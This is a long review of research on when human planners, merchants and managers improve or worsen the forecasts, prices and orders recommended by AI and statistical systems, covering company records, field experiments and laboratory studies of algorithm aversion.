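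Raising the forecast for hot weather would have worked with an older system that ignored the weather. That system would have forecast 100, and the planner would have correctly raised it to 150. Planners who have long used such software may be especially likely to count the heat twice, unless the new system shows how much of its forecast comes from the heat. Discounts are a good example of this problem, because they attract planners' attention even though the AI already has data on them.

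Hoberg, another of the researchers, says that knowing about a local event or a competitor's actions can raise a planner's chance of improving the forecast to more than 70%. The data covered products, weather and holidays, and probably didn't record what each planner knew. The 70% may therefore be the success rate for a group of adjustments, with local knowledge as the likely explanation. Kühne Logistics University reports that the researchers want retailers and AI providers to talk more, so that planners understand what the system already takes into account.

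The six pooled studies give less reason to think that planners use private information well. In their 2025 analysis, Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that forecasters made effective use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. The forecasters seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or not very informative. In a talk on the same data, Fildes and Goodwin mentioned a large error in the previous forecast as one possible reason for adjusting. Useful private information may be rare, as Meehl thought broken-leg cases were. But the evidence would also look weak if planners often had good information that the records didn't mention.

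The pooled average also covers very different companies. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, cite an earlier version of the analysis in which improvements in forecast value added ranged from 16.5% to 84.4% across data sets. These figures seem to be the share of SKUs whose forecasts improved. A company at the low end would do well to restrict adjustments, but one at the high end would lose many useful adjustments by doing the same.

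Some of that variation may come from differences in the quality of the systems. At the British retailer, assuming next week's sales would equal this week's gave a lower average error than either the software or the planners. Fildes and colleagues noticed that none of the companies had tuned its software properly, and Fildes and Goodwin report that some statistical methods used only the last six months of sales. Planners can improve forecasts like these a lot. A good AI system leaves less to correct, which may be why the planners at the European grocer did not improve accuracy on average. The two retailers differ in too many other ways to settle this, so a company that moved from a statistical system to an AI one provides a better comparison.

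### After a costly adjustment

*Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?*, by Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin, examines whether planners become less cautious after an adjustment goes badly wrong, as poker players tend to after losing a lot of money on one hand. It uses 25 months of data from a multinational drug company, covering 774 products with complete records and more than 18,000 adjustments.

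They scored each adjustment by dividing it by the adjustment that would have been perfect:

β = (final forecast − system forecast) / (sales − system forecast)

A perfect adjustment has a β of 1, one half as large as needed has a β of 0.5, and one in the wrong direction has a negative β. An adjustment improves the forecast if β is between 0 and 2. If the system forecasts sales of 100 soft drinks, the planner enters 150 and the shop sells 110, β is 50/10 = 5. Petropoulos and colleagues call an adjustment a big loss if β is below −1 or above 3, meaning the planner's error is more than twice the system's.

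About a quarter of the adjustments were big losses, and only 49% improved the forecast. In the month after a big loss, 33% of adjustments were also big losses, compared with 23% after other adjustments. Planners were more likely to make a very large adjustment after a big loss. They also tended to repeat the direction of their mistake, so someone who had just forecast far too much would often raise the next forecast as well. Final forecasts were 14% less accurate than the system's in the month after a big loss, but 5% more accurate after an adjustment that had helped.

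Petropoulos and colleagues concluded that planners were probably acting on unreliable or misunderstood information and sticking to it after it proved inconsistent with the sales figures. They found evidence against three other explanations. Planners might have deliberately forecast high because running out of a drug is worse than having too much of it, but that should lead to steady, moderate increases, and these planners made occasional very large changes and often lowered forecasts. Planners might also have expected an unusual month to be followed by an opposite one that balanced it. The system should then have made unusually large errors just before the big losses, but its errors were slightly smaller than normal. Finally, planners might have been waiting for a real event that was late. The system's forecast should then have been far off when the event happened, but its errors after two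 big losses in a row were also smaller than normal.

The data don't establish that a big loss changes a planner's behavior. Fifty managers were responsible for the products, and some may have made worse adjustments than others. Their big losses would follow one another even if no loss affected their next adjustment. The measure also counts small mistakes as big losses when the system's forecast is nearly right. If the system forecasts 100, the planner enters 104 and sales are 101, β is 4, although the planner missed by only 3 units. Products that are easy to forecast could therefore collect many big losses that cost the company little.

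### Correcting adjustments with statistics

Software can reduce the damage from these repeated mistakes, whatever their cause. Petropoulos and colleagues tested a rule that averages the system's and the planner's forecasts in the month after a big loss. If the planner raises a forecast from 100 to 140, the final forecast is 120. The averaged forecasts were 3.5% more accurate than the system's. Blocking the adjustments would only have matched the system's accuracy, so even adjustments made after a big loss contained some useful information. Applying the rule only in those months changed the planners' overall accuracy from 2.1% worse than the system's to 1.9% better.

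Fildes and colleagues tested a more flexible correction. They used about 80% of each company's data to estimate how sales had related to the system's forecast and the planner's adjustment, with separate estimates for upward and downward adjustments. If past increases had typically been twice as large as they should have been, the correction would halve the next one. These were the average errors on the data they had held back:

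| Adjustment | System | Planner | Average of the two forecasts | Estimated correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 32.3% | 42.5% | 38.1% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 52.6% | 29.8% | 49.3% | 28.6% |
| Retailer, upward | 30.3% | 47.7% | 38.5% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, downward | 35.2% | 23.6% | 27.8% | 18.9% |

Averaging improved the upward adjustments, which were often too large, but worsened the downward ones because many of those were already too small. The estimated correction improved on the planners' forecasts in every row. But for the manufacturers' upward adjustments, it only brought the average error back to about the system's level, so ignoring those adjustments would have worked about as well by this measure. The improvement at the retailer was much larger, perhaps because the correction removed the safety margin that forecasters habitually added. Some of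 that improvement may also have come from rescaling a poor system forecast.

In their 2025 analysis, Fildes and colleagues also found that a debiasing procedure improved the adjusted forecasts in the pooled data. A practical advantage of such corrections is that planners don't have to be persuaded to change their habits. But planners may put less effort into forecasts that software will alter anyway. They may also learn to exaggerate. A planner who wants to add 20 and knows that the software will halve the change can enter 40, and a correction based on older records will no longer fit. Biases can also change for good reasons, such as training, so a company would have to keep estimating them.

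The software could also help planners learn. The systems at the four companies gave no reliable summary of whether past adjustments had helped. Three had a place to note the reasons for an adjustment, but the forecasters couldn't explain their old adjustments from these notes. Fildes and colleagues suggest making planners choose a reason from a standard list, which might discourage adjustments made without a reason. It would also let a company see which reasons tend to lead to good adjustments.

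### Orders and the work of filling shelves

Correcting planners' habits makes sense if they are mistakes, but some habits are useful. Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2007), in *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment*, studied how store managers at a supermarket chain changed the orders that an automated system recommended. The data covered 19,417 combinations of item and store in five stores. Managers consistently moved orders forward from busy days to quieter ones, which turned out to be useful.

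Suppose the system recommends a case of 24 jars for Saturday, when the shelf will be almost empty. The manager orders it for Thursday instead, when staff have time to unpack it. Staff then have less to do on Saturday, and the shelf is less likely to be empty when the shop is busy. The system's only goal is to keep stock low, and by that measure the change looks wasteful because the shop has to store the jars for two extra days. This is an example of poor fit, because the system did not account for the cost of handling goods in the store or the extra sales that better-stocked shelves could bring.

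The managers' changes depended on how large a case was compared with average demand, how much shelf space the item had and how uncertain its demand was, among other things. Van Donselaar and colleagues used this pattern to write a rule that changed the system's orders the way managers typically did. The rule spread the handling work more evenly than the managers did, while average stock stayed similar. This is probably because a rule is applied consistently, whereas a manager may forget to move an order or be too busy. The company could benefit from the managers' knowledge without asking them to make the same change every week.

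The researchers concluded that the managers added value, but the evidence is indirect because no store followed the unaltered recommendations for comparison. Managers may also have changed orders to suit their own budgets. A manager whose budget includes staff hours but not the cost of holding stock has a reason to move orders to quiet days, even when the extra stock costs the company more than the move saves on labor.

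### Trust, selection and profit

The share of forecasts that planners change depends on their workload as well as their trust. Planners at the European grocer changed about 5% of the AI's forecasts, while managers at the multinational drug company changed 98% of their system's. The managers handled an average of about 22 products each and forecast them monthly, while the grocer needed a forecast for every product in every store every day. The number of forecasts probably explains much more of the difference between the two percentages than trust does.

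A final forecast may also reflect several people's decisions. *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee, 2025) studies an arrangement in which a planner can revise the AI's forecast and a supervisor then chooses which version to use. If the company keeps only the final number, an unchanged forecast could mean that the planner accepted the AI's forecast or that the supervisor rejected the planner's change.

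Planners at the British retailer also tended to adjust the less accurate forecasts. The system's average error was 19% on the forecasts they left alone, 32% on those they raised and 41% on those they lowered. Adjusting the rest as well would probably have helped less, because those forecasts had less error to remove, but the records can't show what planners would have entered. The researchers also left out products with sales or forecasts below 10 units, and they considered only forecasts for the next week or month. Planners may be more useful for longer-range forecasts. *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) found that human intervention complemented machine-learning forecasts best over long horizons with low uncertainty.

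A more accurate forecast doesn't always lead to higher profit. Suppose a shop gains 3 on each unit it sells and loses 1 on each unit left over. The system forecasts 100, the planner changes this to 130, and the shop orders whatever the final forecast is. Customers want 110 units. With the system's forecast, the shop misses 10 sales and earns 300. With the planner's, it has 20 units left over but earns 310, even though the forecast error is twice as large.

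Some of the apparent optimism in company records could be caution of this kind. In an experiment, Fahimnia and colleagues told 313 participants, most of them experienced forecasters, how reliably a company wanted to have a product in stock. When this target was high, participants tended to overestimate demand during promotions. In earlier experiments they describe, stock targets affected forecasts even when participants were told to predict the most likely demand and earned more for accuracy.

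A safety margin in the forecast becomes a problem when the ordering software adds its own. If a planner raises a forecast from 100 units to 120 to be safe, and the software adds a reserve of 20, the shop stocks 140 units.

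## Field experiments on overriding the system

A field experiment compares the results of people's changes with those of the system's unaltered recommendations, a comparison that van Donselaar and colleagues lacked. Suppose the software recommends removing a slow-selling wiper blade from 100 stores, but a merchant (the person who decides which products a retailer carries) wants to keep it. The company keeps the blade in 50 stores picked at random and removes it from the other 50. Customers, weather and competitors differ between the two groups only by chance, so a clear difference in profit must come from the decision about the wiper blade.

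A company can also randomize earlier, by choosing at random which forecasts planners may override before they make any changes. This measures the value of permission to override, and the result is usually smaller. If planners change 5% of the forecasts and raise profit by 10% on each of those products, permission raises total profit by only about 0.5%. With either design, both groups contain a similar mix of easy and difficult products. Company records lack this balance because planners tend to adjust the forecasts that were worse to begin with.

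### Opposite results in spare parts

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha studied a US car parts retailer. Its tool used local car registrations, weather and sales histories to flag underperforming products for removal from particular stores. Merchants rejected more than half of its recommendations. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) explains why these decisions are difficult. A car has about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model, so many parts rarely sell. But a customer whose car won't start will go to another shop rather than wait for a delivery.

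If the retailer buys a part for $40 and sells it for $70, it earns $30 on each sale. The retailer estimated that holding a product in stock for a year costs 25% of the product's cost, which is $10 for this part. The part is therefore worth stocking only if the shop sells more than one every three years. A merchant who remembers the last customer who needed the part could easily keep it for too long.

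The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. The main comparison used the 4,397 products that the tool had flagged in at least 30 stores. For each product, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15% of the stores and the merchant in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profit by 5.77%. The overrides increased profit by more than 23% for growth-stage products, which were new to the market, but reduced it for mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority.

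The merchants probably did better on new products because of what suppliers told them. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets parts from the dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore sees which parts are failing years before independent shops have any sales history. In interviews, merchants said they often talked to suppliers about these failures, and the tool had no access to those conversations.

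*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later experiment with the opposite overall result. Merchants at a spare parts chain could change the demand forecasts that an inventory algorithm used for one group of products. For the other group, the algorithm worked without human intervention. Letting merchants change the forecasts raised profit by 4.92% on average.

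| | Kesavan and Kushwaha | Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele |
|---|---|---|
| What merchants could change | The decision to remove a product from a store | The demand forecast used by the inventory algorithm |
| What the retailer randomized | Stores, separately for each product | Products |
| Size of the main comparison | 4,397 products in 2,815 stores | 17,476 products, 24 merchants and 96 suppliers |
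| Effect of merchants' changes on profit | −5.77% | +4.92% |

Both companies are anonymous, but they are probably the same one. George Mason University reported in 2021 that Kesavan and Kushwaha were working on further experiments with the car parts retailer. The reference list of *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* includes articles about the age of vehicles on the road and the number of parts in a car, so the later company also seems to sell car parts. If it is the same retailer, differences between companies can't explain the opposite results, although the software and staff may have changed between the two studies.

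### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is that merchants know more about demand than about the cost of holding stock. Suppose the system forecasts that the $40 part will sell 0.2 times a year. The part would earn $6 and cost $10 to hold, so the system recommends removing it. The merchant has good reason to expect 0.3 sales a year. If they can only accept or reject the recommendation, they may well reject it because they think the forecast is too low. But if they can enter 0.3 as the new forecast, the system calculates earnings of $9 against a cost of $10 and still removes the part. It keeps the part only if the merchant enters a forecast of more than one sale every three years.

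This is a good argument for letting people change inputs instead of outputs, but neither experiment tests it directly. To do that, a retailer would have to randomly assign merchants or products to the two kinds of override. The experiments also covered different products. The first included only products the tool recommended removing, so a merchant who disagreed always wanted more stock. In the second, merchants could raise or lower a forecast, and the products included some of the company's best sellers.

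Product stage explains little of the difference. Merchants did especially well on growth-stage products in both experiments, but these made up only 3% of the products in the second (521 of 17,476). Kesavan and colleagues show in the later paper's web appendix that merchants also increased profit on the more profitable half of the established products, whereas merchants in the first experiment had lost money on established products.

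The products' profitability is a better explanation. Kesavan and colleagues ranked products by gross margin, meaning units sold in the previous year times the margin on each. The top tenth of products accounted for 62% of the company's gross margin and about two thirds of the gain from merchants' changes. The top fifth accounted for 97% of the gain. Merchants' changes reduced profit in each of the three groups between the 10th and 40th percentiles. Products that a tool flags as underperforming are likely to have low gross margins, so the first experiment may have consisted largely of the kind of products on which merchants also did badly in the second.

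By the same figures, merchants would have gained about 7% more by changing forecasts for only the top 30% of products than by changing them throughout the range, with less than a third of the work. The researchers calculated this from the same data in which they found the pattern, so another company shouldn't expect exactly that cutoff to work. It could still reasonably start by asking merchants to review only its most profitable products.

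Kesavan and colleagues attribute these patterns to merchants' motivation, opportunity and ability. Merchants are more motivated to take care over a product that earns a lot. They have more opportunity to improve the forecast for a new product, because the algorithm has little history to work with. Their ability depends on what they can find out, which the researchers measured by supplier size. Merchants' changes were worth more for products from the 17 large suppliers than from the 79 small ones, perhaps because large suppliers know more about the market or talk to merchants more often.

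Merchants seem to need motivation as well as good information to improve forecasts. Among products from large suppliers, they changed 73% of the high-margin forecasts and 72% of the low-margin ones, but increased profit only on the high-margin products. Across all suppliers, their changes reduced the average squared error by 29% for the high-margin half of products. For the low-margin half, the error rose by 23%, though that increase could be due to chance. So the difference in profit may not arise only because the same improvement in a forecast earns more on a product that sells well. The results suggest that merchants either took more care over the profitable products or knew more about them.

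More accurate forecasts and higher profits didn't always go together. For products from large suppliers, merchants' changes clearly raised profit, but the small improvement in accuracy could have been due to chance. A company that judged those merchants by forecast value added might have stopped them from making profitable changes.

The web appendix also shows how useful an adjustment has to be before it helps. Let e be the system's forecast minus demand, and a the merchant's adjustment. The variance of the final error is

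Var(e + a) = Var(e) + Var(a) + 2 Cov(e, a)

An adjustment, a, adds its own variance, Var(a), to the forecast error. It reduces the total variance only if it offsets the system's error, e, strongly enough that Cov(e, a) is below −½ Var(a). For the retailer's merchants, Var(a) was 2,361 and Cov(e, a) was −2,065, so their adjustments reduced the error variance by about 1,770 (2 × 2,065 − 2,361). A merchant with real private information could still make the forecast worse by adding more variance than the information removed.

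In the regression test of adjustments, these figures give a slope of 2,065/2,361, or 0.87, so the merchants' adjustments should have been about 13% smaller. A slope above 0.5 means that the adjustments reduced the variance of the error. The merchants judged the size of their adjustments much better than the manufacturers' planners in the British records, whose increases were about twice as large as they should have been.

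The estimated gain in profit depends heavily on a few extreme cases. When Kesavan and colleagues left out the most extreme 2% of observations, the estimated gain fell to about a seventh of its size, though it was still clearly above zero. A retailer whose merchants rarely find a big winner might gain much less than 4.92%.

Company records give some support to the result for new products. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* describes data from a large retailer whose managers improved on a predictive model when historical data were limited or uncertainty was high. They did harm when pressure from other people or badly designed incentives influenced their decisions. The merchants in the spare parts experiments may face a mild version of this problem, because the supplier who tells them a new part will sell well profits if the retailer stocks it.

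### New products and distant forecasts

Revilla and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about new products in an experiment at a multinational maker of consumer goods. They studied the company's forecasts for 1,888 SKUs sold through one of China's largest online retailers. The company produced each forecast in six steps, which included estimating the retailer's share of demand and deciding how much weight to give the retailer's own forecast. A machine-learning system handled 873 SKUs alone. For another 746, human forecasters could intervene in the two main steps, and for the remaining 269 they took part in all six. The company assigned SKUs to these groups at random but kept the last group small because it involved so much work.

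The 15 forecasters each had more than four years of experience in online retail. Revilla and colleagues counted a product as new if it had been on sale for less than six months, and measured errors as a percentage of actual demand:

| Products and forecast horizon | System alone | People in two steps | People in all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, 2 weeks | 81% | 100% | 199% |
| New, 13 weeks | 105% | 92% | 223% |
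| Established, 2 weeks | 50% | 31% | 55% |
| Established, 13 weeks | 159% | 135% | 78% |

Involving people in all six steps halved the error for established products 13 weeks ahead, but more than doubled it for new products both two and 13 weeks ahead. For established products two weeks ahead, involving people in two steps gave the best forecasts, and involving them in all six was no better than using the system alone. Moderate involvement may sometimes have worked best because each additional step lets people contribute what they know but also lets them add random error.

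The use of accuracy as the measure in one case and profit in the other doesn't fully explain the conflicting results on new products, because merchants in the second spare parts experiment also reduced the average squared forecast error for growth-stage products by about 60%. A more likely explanation is that the merchants and the forecasters had different information. Car parts merchants could ask suppliers which parts were failing. The consumer goods forecasters could ask their marketing and sales colleagues about plans for a product, but the system already received scheduled promotions and demand signals from the online retailer. Nobody may have known much about demand for a new shampoo, and a forecaster could easily have read too much into a few weeks of sales. If so, a general rule that people should handle new products makes little sense, and a company would first have to ask whether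 anyone knows something about them that the system doesn't.

Although the experiment ran for 50 weeks, Revilla and colleagues analyzed only the forecasts from the final week, in April 2020. This was early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when older sales data may have been an unusually poor guide for the system. The group with full human involvement also contained few new products, probably about 70, so a small number of very bad forecasts could have had a large effect on its average.

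### Blocking the worst price changes

If overrides vary so much in quality, a company might try to predict which ones will help. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, tested this at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. Each week, Zalando's software forecasts demand for a product at 15 discounts in each country. An algorithm then picks a discount between 0% and 70% that should maximize profit while meeting a revenue target. Category managers, who each look after part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override the price, but only by lowering it. Their changes covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

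The managers follow fashion closely and may notice a trend before it appears in the sales data. But they always propose the same discount for a product in every country. If a raincoat needs a 40% discount in a dry country and none in a wet one, the algorithm can set each discount separately, while a manager who proposes 20% everywhere will be wrong in both countries. With about 39,000 products in an average category, managers would find it hard to set separate prices for each country.

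In the first experiment, Huelden and colleagues ranked the managers' price changes by the predicted difference in profit margin between the algorithm's price and the manager's. To limit the risk to the business, they included only the worse half, which left 32,897 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, the company blocked the managers' changes to a random selection of these products, without telling the managers about the experiment. The second experiment lasted 13 days and covered 650,000 products in eight countries. The company blocked all the managers' changes in the treatment group, whatever their predicted quality.

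Similar products compete with each other, which complicates experiments like these. If blocking the discount on one black boot sends customers to a similar boot that is still discounted, the comparison exaggerates how many sales the blocked discount would have produced. Huelden and colleagues therefore randomized groups of similar products together. These were the effects of blocking the managers' changes on the products they had tried to change:

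| Blocked price changes | Price | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, worse half | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment, all | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13% |
| Second experiment, worse half | +14% | −27% | −21% | +11% |
| Second experiment, better half | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The effects of −13% and +11% on profit could be due to chance. The loss of 32% is much clearer evidence that some of the managers' changes were valuable. Blocking their changes had no clear effect on profit across the whole range, which included the many products the managers had left alone.

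The 237% increase looks so large partly because the products earned so little at the managers' prices. A product that earned €1 during the experiment and would have earned €3.37 without the discount shows the same percentage gain. The second experiment also found no effect close to this size. The worse half of its price changes should have been the same kind as those in the first experiment, but the result for that half is compatible only with effects between roughly −9% and +30%. Zalando has reasonable evidence that it should let the better changes through, but the benefit of blocking the others could be small.

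Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount. Managers often lower a price because they fear being left with too much stock. Blocking the discount reduced sales by well over half in the first experiment, so Zalando may have had to sell some of the unsold clothes later at even lower prices. If the profit figures don't fully account for this, they make the managers' changes look worse than they were.

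The good changes may have worked because managers could exceed the algorithm's price limits, rather than because they had private information. Huelden and colleagues predicted the quality of the changes from the company's own forecasts, so the software already had the information needed to identify promising ones. It may have been unable to choose those prices because Zalando limits how far it can change a price from one week to the next. If the best discount for a coat is 40%, but the algorithm can only move from 10% to 20% this week, a manager who chooses 40% improves the price without using any information that the system lacks. Huelden and colleagues believe that this happened, and suggest that the company let people exceed the limits when the forecast supports it. If they are right, some overrides occur because the system's constraints don't suit the work.

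### Changing the recommendation instead of the worker

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, predicted what warehouse workers would do and changed its algorithm's recommendations in advance. The algorithm specifies which items to pack in which box, and in what order, to fill boxes as fully as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by switching to a larger box, which took extra time and used more packaging.

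Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of deviation. In an information deviation, the worker knows something that leads to a better solution, for example that a soft toy will squash into a smaller box. In a complexity deviation, the worker can't or doesn't want to carry out the instructions exactly. Eight items may fit into a small box only if someone turns each one the right way, and a worker with a long line of orders may prefer to fetch a bigger box. Explaining the algorithm wouldn't help much in the second case, because the worker may already believe the solution is correct.

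Researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and a new algorithm changed the instructions for those packages. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020) reports that the new algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

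The new algorithm's instructions worked better because they took account of the workers who had to follow them, even though the old instructions scored better on the measure the old algorithm was designed to optimize. The new algorithm is similar to the rule that van Donselaar and colleagues derived from supermarket managers' orders, but Alibaba tested its version against the original system. The improvement was modest, with about four fifths of the switching remaining. Even among the targeted packages, workers had used the recommended box about 70% of the time under the old algorithm, so recommending larger boxes for all of them would waste packaging on many orders that fit in the smaller ones.

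Building people's habits into a system makes sense only if the habits are useful or too hard to change. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a talk on another field experiment, describes store managers who postponed recommended orders and placed orders when the system recommended none. It attributes both to behavioral biases. The supermarket managers who moved orders to quieter days had a better reason. The two patterns could look the same in a company's order data, and an algorithm trained to imitate managers would learn both. The company would have to know how its staff fill the shelves before deciding whether to copy the managers' changes or discourage them. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, describes an effort to get managers at the fashion chain Zara to follow price recommendations more often.

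Leaving people some choice can have benefits that profit and packing time don't capture. INFORMS's *The Symbiotic Relationship of Humans and AI* (2025) describes a 2024 field experiment by De Lombaert and colleagues in which warehouse workers could choose some of their own picking tasks. The workers' job satisfaction and motivation improved without a loss of productivity. A company deciding whether to remove an override should therefore consider job satisfaction and motivation as well as the errors that removal would prevent, particularly if the company has trouble keeping experienced staff.

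*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment in Peru that tested both replacing managers' decisions and giving staff an additional recommendation. At the country's environmental enforcement agency, managers normally decide which analyst handles which case. The researchers randomly assigned analysts to receive their cases from either a manager or an algorithm, and separately added suggested completion dates to randomly selected cases. Replacing managers with the algorithm reduced the share of cases that analysts completed on time by 5 percentage points, while suggesting a date increased it by about 4.

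Assigning cases is similar to allocating work among planners, and managers may know things about their staff that no database contains, such as who is good at complicated cases or about to go on leave. Managers can still use that knowledge when they are given a suggested date. But the two interventions differed in task as well as in degree of automation, so the result doesn't show that a recommendation always works better than an automatic decision. A fairer test would let some managers change the algorithm's proposed case list, and compare their results with those of managers working alone and the algorithm working alone.

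## Laboratory experiments on errors, the label AI and practice

A field experiment can show that merchants' overrides lost money without showing why the merchants made them. They may have disliked the software, overrated their own memory or believed a supplier's tip. Laboratory experiments can help tell these reasons apart.

### After seeing an algorithm err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on this subject, five studies in which participants chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a person's would determine their pay. In the largest, 1,036 online participants estimated where US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers, using the same facts as the model, such as population and number of major airports. Some participants first made ten practice forecasts and saw how well they had done, some saw how well the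 model had done, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. They then chose whether to be paid for their own forecast or the model's for one more state. An exact answer earned $1, and each rank of error cost 15 cents.

On average, the model missed by about 4.4 ranks and the participants by about 8.3. *Reproducing the original findings*, a re-analysis of the study's data, gives the number of people who bet on the model:

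| What participants saw before choosing | Bet on the model |
|---|---|
| Neither set of results | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own results | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's results | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 106 of 255 (42%) |

People who saw only the model's results may have learned that it was less accurate than they had assumed, which is a sensible reason to trust it less. That doesn't explain why most people who saw both sets of results still bet on their own forecasts, since about nine in ten of them had seen the model outperform them. Across the whole study, participants' own forecasts would have earned them 30 cents on average and the model's 49 cents.

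Participants' average confidence in the model, which they rated from 1 to 5, was 3.75 in the control group and 3.36 among people who had seen both sets of results. Confidence in their own forecasts hardly differed, at 2.92 and 2.90. Confidence in the model may have dropped more partly because people expected more of it to begin with. Even after seeing its errors, they had more confidence on average in the model than in themselves. Across all five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, so a model may have to seem clearly better before people give up their own judgment.

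In another of the studies, 354 people chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts. Those who had seen the model's results were again less likely to choose it, so pride in one's own forecasts isn't the whole explanation. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found a further reason in seven experiments with consumers. People tended to assume that algorithms, unlike humans, can't learn from their mistakes, and telling them that an algorithm could learn reduced their aversion. This assumption was roughly true of older planning software with fixed settings, but it is often false of a model that the company retrains on new sales data.

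### Preferring an algorithm's advice

Other experiments found the opposite preference. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess the weight of a 164-pound man from a photograph, then showed them advice of 163 pounds and let them revise their guess. Half read that the advice came from an algorithm and half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when it was attributed to the algorithm, and 30% when it was attributed to other people. At those rates, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would have moved to 152 with the algorithm's advice and 149 with other people's.

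People also gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to other people's when they forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 versus 0.21) and when they predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected participants to give the algorithm 14 percentage points less weight than other people's advice, but participants gave it about 11 points more.

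These findings are compatible with those on algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues measured reactions to an algorithm before anyone had seen its results, and mostly compared it with advice from other people. When they reused the airline task, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own. In the earlier airline study, 54% of the control group chose the model over their own estimates, compared with 42–44% of people who had seen its errors. The samples and payments differed, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. But people can prefer an algorithm's estimate to a stranger's, prefer it less strongly to their own, and reject it after seeing its errors. Planners usually compare the software's forecast with their own opinion and see its errors every week, and both make aversion more likely.

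People can also prefer an algorithm's advice and still use it too little. In another experiment, participants learned that an algorithm's estimate drew on 314 people's guesses. They should have adopted the estimate almost entirely, but they moved their own guesses only about a third of the way toward it.

Professionals may be less receptive than these results suggest. Logg and colleagues also gave advice to 70 national security professionals, who made forecasts at work more often than the 301 online participants in the same experiment. The online participants gave more weight to advice labeled as an algorithm's, while the professionals gave little weight to either kind. As a result, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online participants' when the advice came from an algorithm. The accuracy comparison covers only three events, and the advice on one was badly wrong, so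 it is weak evidence about professionals' skill. The finding that professionals were reluctant to revise their forecasts is better supported.

Later reviews make a general dislike of algorithms look less likely. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 experimental results from 76,142 people on how consumers respond to AI. On average, responses to AI were 0.21 standard deviations less favorable than responses to the alternative. If the responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person judging an AI would respond less favorably than one judging the alternative about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The aversion was weaker in more realistic studies and had almost disappeared in the most recent ones. People were more averse to robots than to algorithms, and more averse to uses in transport and public safety than to uses in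 business.

Another review, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), attributes the mixed results to differences between tasks. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, it covers more than 160 studies and finds that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. One example is predicting a product's sales. *In Praise of Computation* found people about equally divided between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. After learning something about the algorithm, many changed their minds in its favor, but many did not. People therefore seem to accept an algorithm readily at first for demand forecasting, so planners' resistance is more likely to come from seeing how it performs or from confidence in their own judgment.

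### A small power to adjust

If people dislike having to accept forecasts that they think are wrong, even a limited right to change them might help. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). In the first study, 288 people forecast high school students' percentiles on a math test and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. Everyone learned that a statistical model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some participants had to choose between using only the model's 20 forecasts and using only their own. Others could change the model's forecasts within limits if they chose to use it. These were the shares who chose the model in the first three studies:

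| Task | No changes allowed | Small change to every forecast | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores, laboratory | 32% | 76% (up to 10 percentiles) | 73% |
| Airline passengers, online | 47% | 75% (up to 5 ranks) | 77% |
| Test scores, online | 47% | 71%, 71% and 68% (up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles) | Not tested |

Being allowed to change forecasts by two percentiles persuaded almost as many people as being allowed to change them by ten, even though a two-percentile change can do little about an average error of 17.5. Participants who could move forecasts by up to ten percentiles moved them by about five, and those who could move them by up to two moved them by 1.3. They seem to have cared more about having some say in the result than about making any particular correction.

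Limiting the size of changes worked better than limiting their number. In the airline study, far more people used the model when they could change ten forecasts freely than when they couldn't change any. But some made large changes that cancelled the benefit, so the group was no more accurate overall. In a fourth study, 818 participants used an assigned method for ten forecasts, learned how they had done and then chose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied, more tolerant of its errors and more willing to use it again. Participants allowed limited adjustments got better results over the two rounds than those allowed unlimited ones.

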